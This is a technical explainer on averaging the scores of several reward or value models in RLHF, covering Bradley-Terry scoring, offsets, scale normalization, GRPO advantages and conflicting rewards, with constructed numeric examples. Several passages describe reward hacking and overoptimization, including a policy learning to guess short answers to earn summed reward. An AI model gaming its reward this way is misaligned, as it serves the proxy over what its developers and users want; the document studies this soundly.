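# Averaging the scores of several reward or value models: when the combined signal conflicts

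## What is averaged, and what the claim says

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers train language models on these scores when nobody can write down a formula for the quality they want, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the readability of a summary. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Any single reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores tends to learn to exploit them. So many researchers train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that the mistakes partly cancel.

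Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rely on quite different features of an answer. One claim is that averaging the scores of such models produces a conflicting, "non-monotonic" signal that gives poor guidance to a system trained on it.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model are usually comparisons: a person looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the network until the numbers fit the picks. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. For a prompt x and answers y and y′,

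P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two to about 88%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. For a single pair, the loss is 0.13 if the answer the person chose leads by two points and 2.13 if the rejected answer does.

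Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. This free constant can vary from prompt to prompt and from model to model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the median or the minimum of several models' scores meaningless, so they add a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The plain mean is safer because the models' constants average to another constant, which shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally and doesn't change their order.

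A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person picked. It does not measure how the model arrives at its scores.

### Scores for unfinished answers

A value model also returns a number, but for an unfinished answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls the model's input a state, which is the prompt plus the text written so far. For a state s, the model estimates V(s) = E[G | s], where G is the total reward still to come. That expectation depends on which model finishes the answer, so a value is specific to a particular policy, the RLHF term for the model that produces the answers.

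If a policy would correctly finish a half-written solution to a maths problem in three attempts out of ten, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the right value for that half-solution is 0.3. If the policy succeeds six times out of ten after more training, the right value becomes 0.6. *TPPO* (2026) derives the general result that, when the reward comes only at the end, the value model estimates the success probability of the policy's own continuations, so its target changes whenever the policy changes. During training, developers therefore usually freeze the reward model, and they refit the value model after each batch of answers, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. Two value models can thus give different numbers and both be right, each for its own policy. Two reward models that estimate the same people's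 judgment may give scores for a prompt that differ by the free constant, but if they disagree about the gap between two answers, at least one of them is wrong.

In training, the value serves as a baseline. The advantage is the reward an answer earned minus this value, and it measures whether a step turned out better or worse than expected.

### What a policy does with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy draws n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and only the order of the scores matters.

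Even so, the selected answers differ from what the policy would normally produce. Researchers measure this difference with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 answers to 8.4 for 12,500.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less so. A common form of the goal is to maximize

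average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the current policy, π₀ the model that training started from, and λ sets the price of drifting away from it. The price exists because a reward model has learned from comparisons of a certain kind of text, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that text. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, the penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place and merely keeps the policy nearer to home. The size of score differences matters here too: an answer that leads by three points pulls harder on the policy than one that leads by a tenth of a point.

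### One answer through an average

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the average of k reward models as

R̄(x, y) = (R₁(x, y) + … + R_k(x, y)) / k.

The usual ensemble had five models trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in their random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The trained models reached 60 to 75% accuracy.

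In a constructed example, someone asks why ice floats, and the policy writes a short answer and a long one. Three reward models separately score the short answer 1.4, 0.9 and −0.5, for a mean of 0.6, and the long answer 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.5. Best-of-2 picks the short answer, although the third model scored the long answer much higher. Reinforcement learning also subtracts a drift penalty from the mean. If the policy now gives the short answer a log-probability of −40, the starting model gave it −42, and λ is 0.1, then the penalty on this sample is 0.2 and the reward used in the update is 0.4. The steps after averaging don't use the three separate scores, so they would treat an answer that got 0.6 from every model the same way.

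Outside RLHF, engineers call this design late fusion, which means combining the outputs of independently trained models that share no internal representation. *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) uses it to predict how well people perform a task from one model of eye measurements and one of heart measurements. It keeps the two models' prediction when they agree and uses another trained model to decide when they conflict, whereas a mean applies the same rule in both cases. According to *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), processing each signal separately stops a strong one from crowding out weaker ones, but it loses evidence that appears only when the signals are processed together.

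Ensemble members can also differ in much more than their random seed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) averages the predictions of reward models trained on different kinds of human feedback, such as comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. For some pairs of feedback types, agents trained on the average did clearly better than agents trained on either type alone.

Weight averaging merges the models into a single network by averaging their parameters, and that network then gives a single score. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *WARM* for reward models that share the same pretraining, partly because running every model separately takes more computation as the number of models grows.

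### Internal paths and outputs

A reward model's internal path is the set of features and computations it uses to produce a score. One model's score might depend mostly on factual accuracy and another's on tone and layout, yet both models might give similar scores to most everyday answers.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the activity of their intermediate layers. If the outputs differ, the internals must differ too, unless the last layer accounts for the whole gap. But networks with matching outputs can still have very different internals. Researchers comparing internals also have to decide what counts as a difference, since two networks may contain the same neurons in another order, or one network's activity may be a rotated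 copy of the other's.

The clearest example is a toy problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient descent, and both produced the same image of a skull. Each hidden neuron's activity can also be viewed as a picture, and these pictures showed that the networks differed internally. The evolved network built the skull from fairly orderly, reusable parts, while the trained one had broken the same regularities into disconnected, tangled pieces. These networks are very different from a reward model, but they show that two networks can behave identically on all inputs while computing their outputs differently.

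Averaging the outputs of those two networks would give the skull again. A mean is calculated only from scores, so a difference in path can affect the mean only if it leads to different scores for some answer.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles in which one language model processes the text once and several small networks, called heads, each convert the result into a score. The mean of these scores serves as the reward, and their standard deviation serves as a measure of uncertainty. The ensemble members share nearly all their computation but can still score the same answer differently.

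### Four meanings of "non-monotonic"

A monotonic quantity moves in only one direction as another quantity increases. The claim about averages leaves both quantities unspecified, and there are at least four candidates.

The narrowest reading concerns the averaging formula. The mean would be non-monotonic in its members if raising one member's score for an answer, with the other members' scores fixed, could ever lower it. Whether this can happen is a matter of algebra, so experiments are irrelevant.

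One could instead look at how the mean changes with some property of the answers, such as length. In a constructed example, one model gives scores of 0, 1.0 and 1.2 to answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and another gives 0, −0.2 and −1.5. Each model's scores move in only one direction as length increases, but their mean rises from 0 to 0.4 and then falls to −0.15. This need not be a fault, since the best length may well be in the middle.

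In the RLHF literature, the rise and fall that people worry about is usually overoptimization, in which the proxy score that training optimizes keeps climbing while true quality improves for a time and then declines. To measure the decline, experimenters often use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for this measurable loss and uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for behaviour that earns proxy reward in ways the people in charge would not endorse. Overoptimization can occur even when the averaging formula is well behaved, and it can also occur with a single reward model.

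Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that whether adding a member helps an ensemble depends on how performance is measured. If the members are interchangeable, meaning there is no reason to expect one to do better than another, adding members never raises the expected loss of the average, provided that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Classification error is not convex, and adding members can increase it. In their test on images of skin lesions, accuracy followed no clear trend as the ensemble grew. It improved on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and worsened on those it would get wrong, because extra members move the average closer to that ensemble's prediction. For reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference, so adding interchangeable members cannot raise the expected loss, but it can raise the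 share of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

Agents trained on an ensemble's scores may also perform worse than agents trained on a single model's scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports this for evaluative, demonstrative and corrective feedback, over four training runs, but it also reports large gains for comparative and descriptive feedback.

### The claim in three parts

No study seems to have tested the claim as a whole. It does break into three statements that mathematics or experiments can settle:

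1. Reward models with equal accuracy use different features to arrive at their scores.
2. The mean of such models therefore gives conflicting guidance about which answers are better.
3. A policy that learns from the mean, or that someone selects by it, produces worse answers as a result.

Each of these can be true without the next. Equal accuracy puts only a loose limit on disagreement. Two models that each order 70 of 100 pairs correctly might order all 100 alike, or might differ on as many as 60 if they never get the same pair wrong. How often models that use different features disagree depends on the answers being scored, and a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers.

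"Conflicting guidance" also needs a definition. It could mean that the members rank the same two answers in opposite orders, that their scores push an update in opposite directions, or that the mean itself favours an answer it should not. "Worse" needs a comparison. A policy trained on the mean might do worse than one trained on the best single member, though nobody knows beforehand which member that is. If it did worse than a policy trained on a typical member, that would be a much more serious objection to averaging.

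## What averaging does to the ranking of answers

Whether a mean gives conflicting guidance about which answers are better is partly a question of algebra. On three points the algebra favours averaging.

### What a mean guarantees

If one of k models' scores for an answer rises by d and all the other scores stay the same, the mean for that answer rises by d/k. A plain average is therefore monotonic in the narrowest sense, however the models compute their scores.

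A mean also respects unanimity. Its gap between two answers A and B is the average of the members' gaps:

R̄(A) − R̄(B) = ([R₁(A) − R₁(B)] + … + [R_k(A) − R_k(B)]) / k.

The gap between two answers' mean scores is the average of the members' gaps. If every member scores A above B, all of those gaps are positive, so A also has the higher mean. An answer with the top score from every member therefore has the top mean. The gap in means also can't be larger than the largest of the members' gaps or smaller than the smallest.

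Pooling everybody's comparisons and fitting a single reward model to them is a close alternative to averaging, but it lacks this property. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Even when every person ranks one answer above another, fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss can put the two in the wrong order. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features, so their comparison hardly affects the loss, and the fit to the other answers determines which one scores higher.

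The third guarantee is that a mean can't rank answers in a cycle, as majority voting can. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a standard example in which three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority has no best answer even though each rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can represent a set of pairwise preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. A mean avoids cycles because it gives each answer one number, and numbers can always be put in order. If the three raters were reward models that gave 3, 2 and 1 points to their first, second and third choices, all three answers would tie with a mean of 2. If the first model gave A 4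 points instead of 3, A would win.

Averaging takes into account how far apart each model scores two answers, while a majority vote counts only which answer each model scores higher. Suppose two models score A above B by 0.1 and a third scores B above A by 1. A majority vote picks A, but the mean is higher for B. Choosing B is sensible if a lead of 1 means much more than a lead of 0.1, but a mistake if the third model just uses a wider scale.

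### Where peaks and dips come from

None of this determines how the mean changes as an answer gets longer, friendlier or more detailed. In a constructed example, let t be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. One member's score, r₁ = t, rises with length, and another's, r₂ = −t²/8, falls. Their mean, t/2 − t²/16, rises to 1 at t = 4, then falls, passing 0 at t = 8. The mean peaks at 400 words because r₁ rises by one point per hundred words at every length, while r₂ falls at a rate of t/4, which reaches one point per hundred words at t = 4 and exceeds it afterward.

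If both members' scores rose with length, the mean would rise too, so this kind of peak requires the scores to move in opposite directions. That condition isn't sufficient, however. With r₂ = −t/2, the mean would be t/4, which has no peak because r₂ always falls more slowly than r₁ rises.

Members can also prefer different answer lengths. In one constructed example, two members have bell-shaped scores of width 1, exp(−(t−2)²/2) and exp(−(t−6)²/2), where t is the length in hundreds of words. The first score is highest at 200 words and the second at 600. In another constructed example, the scores are parabolas with the same centres, −(t−2)² and −(t−6)².

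| Length t | Bell centred on 2 | Bell centred on 6 | Mean of bells | Parabola centred on 2 | Parabola centred on 6 | Mean of parabolas |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −16 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −16 | 0 | −8 |

The bells average to two peaks with a dip between them, while the parabolas average to a single peak at 400 words, a length that neither member scores highest. The results differ because the two shapes fall away from their peaks differently. Going from 200 to 400 words lowers the first parabola's score by 4 points and raises the second's by 12, so the average rises. For the bells, the same move lowers the first score by 0.86 and raises the second by only 0.135, because a bell is nearly flat far from its centre and moving somewhat closer barely raises the score. Bells produce a dip only if their centres are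 more than two widths apart. If they were centred on 200 and 350 words, they would average to one peak at 275.

The two-peaked mean does look like conflicting guidance, because best-of-n would return a short answer to one prompt and a long answer to the next, depending on which answers the policy sampled.

In all these examples, the members differ in direction or in the length they score highest, and the formulas don't include how they compute their scores. The claim about conflict holds only if different ways of computing scores lead to different slopes or peaks on answers that the policy actually writes.

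For summaries, an average score that peaks at medium length could well be right. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while models tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. If the best length lies in between, an average of the two kinds of score that peaked there would be a better guide than either kind alone. A dip at medium length can also be right, since some questions deserve either one line or a full tutorial. We therefore can't tell whether the average is wrong from its shape alone, without knowing how true quality varies with length.

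### A shared benefit that the mean can lose

Unanimity applies only to pairs of answers, so the answer with the highest average score can lack a feature that every member's top answer shares. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a toy example. An agent must move from a starting state to one of three others and stay there. Each state has three features. One reward function counts only the first feature, and another counts only the second. Maximizing the first reward leads to state s₂ and maximizing the second leads to s₃, and the third feature equals 1 in both states. Maximizing the mean of the two leads to s₄, where the third feature is 0.

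As a constructed example, let the features be (1, 0, 1) in s₂, (0, 1, 1) in s₃ and (0.9, 0.9, 0) in s₄. One reward function scores only the first feature and the other only the second, so s₂ and s₃ both average 0.5, while s₄ averages 0.9. s₄ therefore ranks first, although it lacks the third feature. An agent that followed either reward alone would obtain that feature, but only as a by-product, because neither reward gives it any weight. If true quality depended mostly on the third feature, an agent that followed the mean would do worse than one that followed either reward alone, as the claim predicts.

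Krasheninnikov and colleagues see a reason to value such a by-product, because in their setting both rewards are imperfect evidence about the same person. For instance, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. If two such sources lead to the same behaviour in some respect, that behaviour is probably wanted. A household robot that would use soap on the dishes under either reward shouldn't have to ask about soap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that this inference is wrong when both rewards lead to the same bad behaviour.

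Their remedy, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours where averaging mixes scores:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run follows the first reward with probability b and otherwise follows the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.

Repeating the steps gives a range of candidate reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if an agent follows any of them, its average features are a mixture of those the two original rewards produce. In the toy problem, the third feature is 1 in both behaviours, so it is 1 in every mixture. They also prove that the true return from any candidate is at least as high as the return from the worse of the two original rewards. The toy problem shows that a mean of scores does not have this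 guarantee.

The method takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs its own round of inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm also needs a known environment with states it can list. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that even one candidate could take too much computation in realistic settings, and a language model has far too many possible answers to list.

MIRD also loses some protection against errors in the rewards. In a simulated kitchen, an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast, and couldn't undo either step. One reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The planner was supposed to avoid destroying options that any candidate reward might favour. Since every simulated run ended in cake or toast, no candidate favoured pasta, and the agent made dough. If both 3s were mistakes and the person wanted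 pasta, the agent could no longer make it. A variant that also simulates rewards pieced together from the two inputs, feature by feature, kept the flour, but unlike MIRD, it doesn't guarantee that shared features are preserved.

### Offsets, and ten models that score one answer differently

The toy problem takes the scores at face value, but learned scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If a rule ranks answers by their lowest score, this constant can decide which one wins. For example, suppose one member gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 0. The lowest score is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If 5 is added to both of the second member's scores, the lowest score is still 1 for A but is now 2 for B, so B wins. A's mean score is 0.5 higher than B's in both cases. A ranking by the median of three members can also flip in this way. Eisenstein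 and colleagues note that a model trained on a separate label for each answer, such as whether it is factual, doesn't have this arbitrary constant.

Offsets also make models look more divided than they are. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one plain, correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues then ran all ten on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and calculated the variance across the models. The scoring scale runs from 1 to 20, and the table gives medians.

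| RewardBench part | Variance of the accepted answer's score | Variance of its lead over the rejected answer |
|--|--|--|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of two points, which is a lot for models that differ only by chance. If a model's errors on the two answers were independent and equally large, the lead would have about twice the variance of a single score. It has much less, so most of the spread consists of offsets that cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. On reasoning prompts, these offsets make up almost all of the spread. On chat prompts, some real disagreement remains, and the average variance of the lead, 2.37, is well above the median, so a minority of prompts must account for much of it. Models that disagree about the size of the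 lead may still rank the answers in the same order, since one might put the accepted answer ahead by one point and another by four.

The ten models are also heads on one shared network, like the ensembles in *RewardUQ*. Banerjee and colleagues froze the body of a trained reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model, and trained only the ten heads, each a single linear layer. A wide spread of scores is therefore poor evidence that models compute them in different ways.

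### Scales

Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks answers, but multiplying them by a constant can. The comparisons used to train a single Bradley-Terry model fix the scale of its scores, because doubling them all would change the predicted probabilities. But models trained on different data can still have quite different spreads, and so can rewards of different kinds. If one model's scores for typical answers differ by 0.2 and another's by 4, the second determines nearly every ranking.

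*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes this problem in training image generators with two rewards, a Bradley-Terry preference score and a checklist of 0s and 1s for how faithfully the image follows the prompt. Because the spreads of these rewards differ so much, the one with the higher variance dominates a weighted sum, and good weights are extremely hard to find. In a simulated kitchen used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, one reward gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points. An agent that maximized the sum always made toast.

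Averaging can hide a weakness in an answer even when the scores are on comparable scales. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare answers with a reference answer on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality. Another has a 45% chance on the first quality and a 99% chance on the second. Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms of odds, so adding scores multiplies odds, and the product is 81 for both answers (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99). The sum of the scores therefore treats them as equally good, although the second answer will probably lose to the reference on the first quality.

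Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the reference answer's score, convert the result into a probability and add the logarithms of the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent, this ranks answers by their chance of being good on both counts, which is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. The subtraction is essential because adding a constant to all of one model's scores can change the ranking under this transformation, though not under a mean. In their experiments, training on the transformed scores improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training on the raw sum did. The method suits models that score separate qualities. When all the models estimate the same quality, it may be right for a confident score to outweigh a doubtful one.

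### The usual normalizations

Developers mostly deal with scale by putting every member's scores on a common footing before adding them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the usual options:

- Fixed weights leave the scores as they are and multiply each member's by a chosen number. They need a lot of tuning and may not suit every prompt.
- Ranks replace each score with the answer's place among the candidates, which solves the scale problem but discards the size of the differences.
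- Min–max scaling stretches each member's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a single outlier can squash all the rest together.
- Z-scores subtract a member's average and divide by its standard deviation. Averages and deviations calculated beforehand may no longer fit when the answers change.

*SCORE* (2025), which combines rewards for generated audio, prefers z-scores because rewards on the same range can still have very different distributions.

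The average and deviation used to normalize each model's scores can be calculated over different sets of answers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the current training batch, and *DARC* (2026) uses the candidates for a single prompt. Calculating them separately for each prompt removes the offset, the constant a model adds to all its scores for that prompt. If they are calculated across a batch, the offsets remain and widen the measured spread, so a model whose offset varies widely between prompts has less influence.

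The result also depends on whether rewards are standardized before or after they are added. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a common training method that draws a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and then standardizes the totals within the group. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Standardizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so an answer that satisfies both criteria leads by twice as much as one that satisfies only one. Training with this change did better on tool use, maths and programming tasks. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, it raised both image rewards, whereas training on either one alone had made the other worse.

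Standardizing each reward separately doesn't resolve a true opposition, though. Liu and colleagues also mention three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. They write that separate standardization keeps the differences between the answers. It does so within each reward, but the two standardized sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for all three answers.

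Standardizing within a group of answers can break the first guarantee of a plain mean. In a constructed example, member 1 gives answers A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and 1, and member 2 gives them 0, 5 and 1. After each member's scores are converted to z-scores, the means are 0.15 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.23 for C, so A wins. If member 1's score for A then rises from 2 to 10 and nothing else changes, the means become 0.24, 0.29 and −0.53, and B wins. A's mean rose, but B's rose more, because the higher score widened member 1's spread and moved B from 1.22 to 0.82 standard deviations below member 1's mean. With raw scores, A's mean would have risen from 1 to 5, passing B's 2.5.

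Rescaling can therefore make an answer lose first place when one member raises its score, regardless of how the members compute their scores internally. If every member prefers one answer to another, the combined score still does too, because a z-score never reverses a member's own order. Using the same average and standard deviation for every group would restore the guarantee that a higher score from one member never removes an answer from first place, since the result would again be a weighted mean with fixed weights. However, those numbers could become outdated as the policy's answers change.

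## What opposed scores do to a training update

Reinforcement learning responds to how answers rank by mean score and to how far apart those scores are. When two models score the same answers in opposite ways, averaging shrinks the gaps. The effect on the policy depends largely on whether the training method widens them again.

### The gradient of a mean reward

Reinforcement learning moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. This direction is the policy gradient:

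g = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that makes answer y more likely, and the reward r only multiplies it. If r is the mean of k members' scores, the gradient is therefore the mean of the gradients the members would produce alone, (g₁ + … + g_k) / k. The drift penalty adds one term, regardless of k.

Two members conflict when the inner product of their gradients, g₁ · g₂, is negative. A small step along one member's gradient then raises that member's expected score and lowers the other's. Researchers usually report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths and runs from −1 to 1. If two gradients are equally long and have cosine c, their mean is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either one. That is 87% at a cosine of 0.5, 71% at 0, 50% at −0.5 and 0% at −1.

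Conflict slows training on the mean score, but it doesn't necessarily lower either member's score. If the two gradients are equally long, a small step along their mean raises both expected scores unless the gradients are exact opposites. A member's expected score falls only if its gradient is sufficiently shorter than the other's. When the cosine between them is −0.5, for example, it must be less than half as long.

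Measuring the conflict between gradients directly requires computing a full gradient for every member. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) derives the cosine between two rewards' gradients on the same answers. The cosine depends on the advantages each reward assigns and on how much making one answer likelier also makes the others likelier. If the answers had no such overlap and their gradients were equally long, the cosine would equal the correlation between the two rewards' scores. Answers to the same prompt do overlap, so the correlation is only a rough estimate of the cosine, but it can be computed from the scores alone.

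### How a gap of 0.05 becomes a full update

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It does without a value model. The policy draws a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) sets out, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, and a group with identical rewards contributes nothing.

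In a constructed example, two models rank four answers in opposite orders. Their scores would cancel exactly if the second model's last score were 1, but it is 1.1.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Mean, centred | Mean, centred and divided |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | −0.0125 | −0.58 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.0125 | −0.58 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.0125 | −0.58 |
| D | 4 | 1.1 | 2.55 | 0.0375 | 1.73 |

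The population standard deviation of the four means is about 0.022, so dividing by it multiplies every gap by about 46. D gets an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. Member 1's scores alone, which put D a full point ahead of the next answer, would have given it 1.34. If member 2 had scored D at 1.0, there would have been no update. If it had scored D at 0.9, only 0.2 lower than it did, D's advantage would have been −1.73, the lowest possible.

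The division doesn't change the order of the answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes it as keeping every sign while weighting each group by the inverse of its spread. On a prompt where both members gave scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the centred means would be about 50 times as spread out as in the example, but after the division both prompts move the policy equally hard. The gradient of the mean is then no longer exactly the mean of the members' normalized gradients, because the standard deviation depends non-linearly on all the rewards, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

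Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean alone shortens the expected-reward gradient slightly but preserves its direction. The prompt in the example would then barely change the policy, which seems right when the members' scores nearly cancel out. The drawback is slower training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did.

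The example is also extreme, since the two members' scores have a correlation of −0.9997. If two members have equal spreads, the mean's spread is 71% of theirs at a correlation of 0 and 22% at −0.9, so the extra stretching is a factor of 1.4 or 4.5 rather than 50. Near-perfect opposition should be rare over many answers, but it can happen by chance in a group of only four, especially if the answers are about equally good and the scores differ mainly because of the members' errors.

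A single reward model can cause the same problem. When an image reward model gives nearly identical scores to similar images, dividing by the standard deviation of those scores inflates the small, noisy differences between them, and the image generator learns to optimize for those differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage."

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested how much damage this can do by training language-model agents on simulated household tasks. The agents received 10 points for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the remaining differences came mostly from the small reward, and the division scaled them up to full size. Lowering the small reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, because the weight cancels out in the division. The agents finished with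 a success rate of 1% or less at all three weights. Removing only the division restored success to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. The same arithmetic applies when members' scores cancel out, although the leftover differences here came from a deliberately small reward.

### Unequal spreads

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, give a formula for how much each reward contributes to a normalized update. They train language models to predict the outcomes of past events without using information from after a cutoff date. One reward measures the quality of the prediction, and another falls with each leaked fact. Suppose a developer mixes them with weight α on the leakage reward. If S is a reward's standard deviation within the group and A its own normalized advantage, then

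A_mix = [(1 − α) S_perf / S_mix] · A_perf + [α S_leak / S_mix] · A_leak.

With α = 0.5, the ratio of the two coefficients equals the ratio of the spreads. If prediction scores vary ten times as much as leakage scores, they carry ten times the weight, and if the gap is large enough, the leakage scores have almost no effect on the update. Differences in scale between members therefore distort updates as well as rankings.

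In the constructed example, the members' spreads are 1.12 and 1.08, so neither dominates, but the spread of their mean is so small that the formula gives coefficients of 25.8 and 25.1. If the members had agreed perfectly, the coefficients would have added up to 1. For D, member 1 contributes 34.6 and member 2 contributes −32.9, for a total of 1.73.

Zhang and Stadie point out that their leakage and prediction-quality rewards will conflict whenever answers with leaked facts predict better. They train each group of answers on only one reward, using the leakage reward if any answer in the group contains a leaked fact and the prediction-quality reward otherwise. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This works because avoiding leakage clearly comes first, whereas neither of two models of the same goal has priority over the other.

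### When one reward is easier to earn

A sum of rewards can also mislead a policy even without the division. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study pairs of rewards such as one point for a correct maths answer and one point for a short one. In a constructed version, a bare guess is always short and never correct, while a careful solution is correct 60% of the time and never short. The guess earns 1 point and the solution averages 0.6, so a policy that maximizes the sum learns to guess.

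Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up at the easier behaviour in a simple model of this kind, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. The result covers any way of combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives a higher score for one success than for none. In their simulation, training without the division ended in the same place. True quality, which they set at 90% correctness and 10% brevity, first rose and then fell, even though each reward was accurate about what it measured. The policy initially learned to make some attempt instead of none, and only later drifted from solving to guessing.

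The effect was also large in real training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the summed scores solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers.

### Filtering and balancing

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, try to keep opposed signals out of the update. Their method builds on GDPO, in which Liu and colleagues standardize each reward before adding. That order of operations already prevents the blow-up in the constructed example: the four averaged advantages all lie within 0.02 of zero. GD²PO then discards conflicted answers in one of two ways. The hard filter drops any answer with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. The softer filter computes

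|sum of the advantages| / sum of their absolute values

and drops the answer if the result is below a threshold. Advantages of 1 and −0.2 give 0.67, so the answer survives a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.8. Finally, the method multiplies each prompt's update by the share of answers it kept. The hard filter would drop all four answers in the example.

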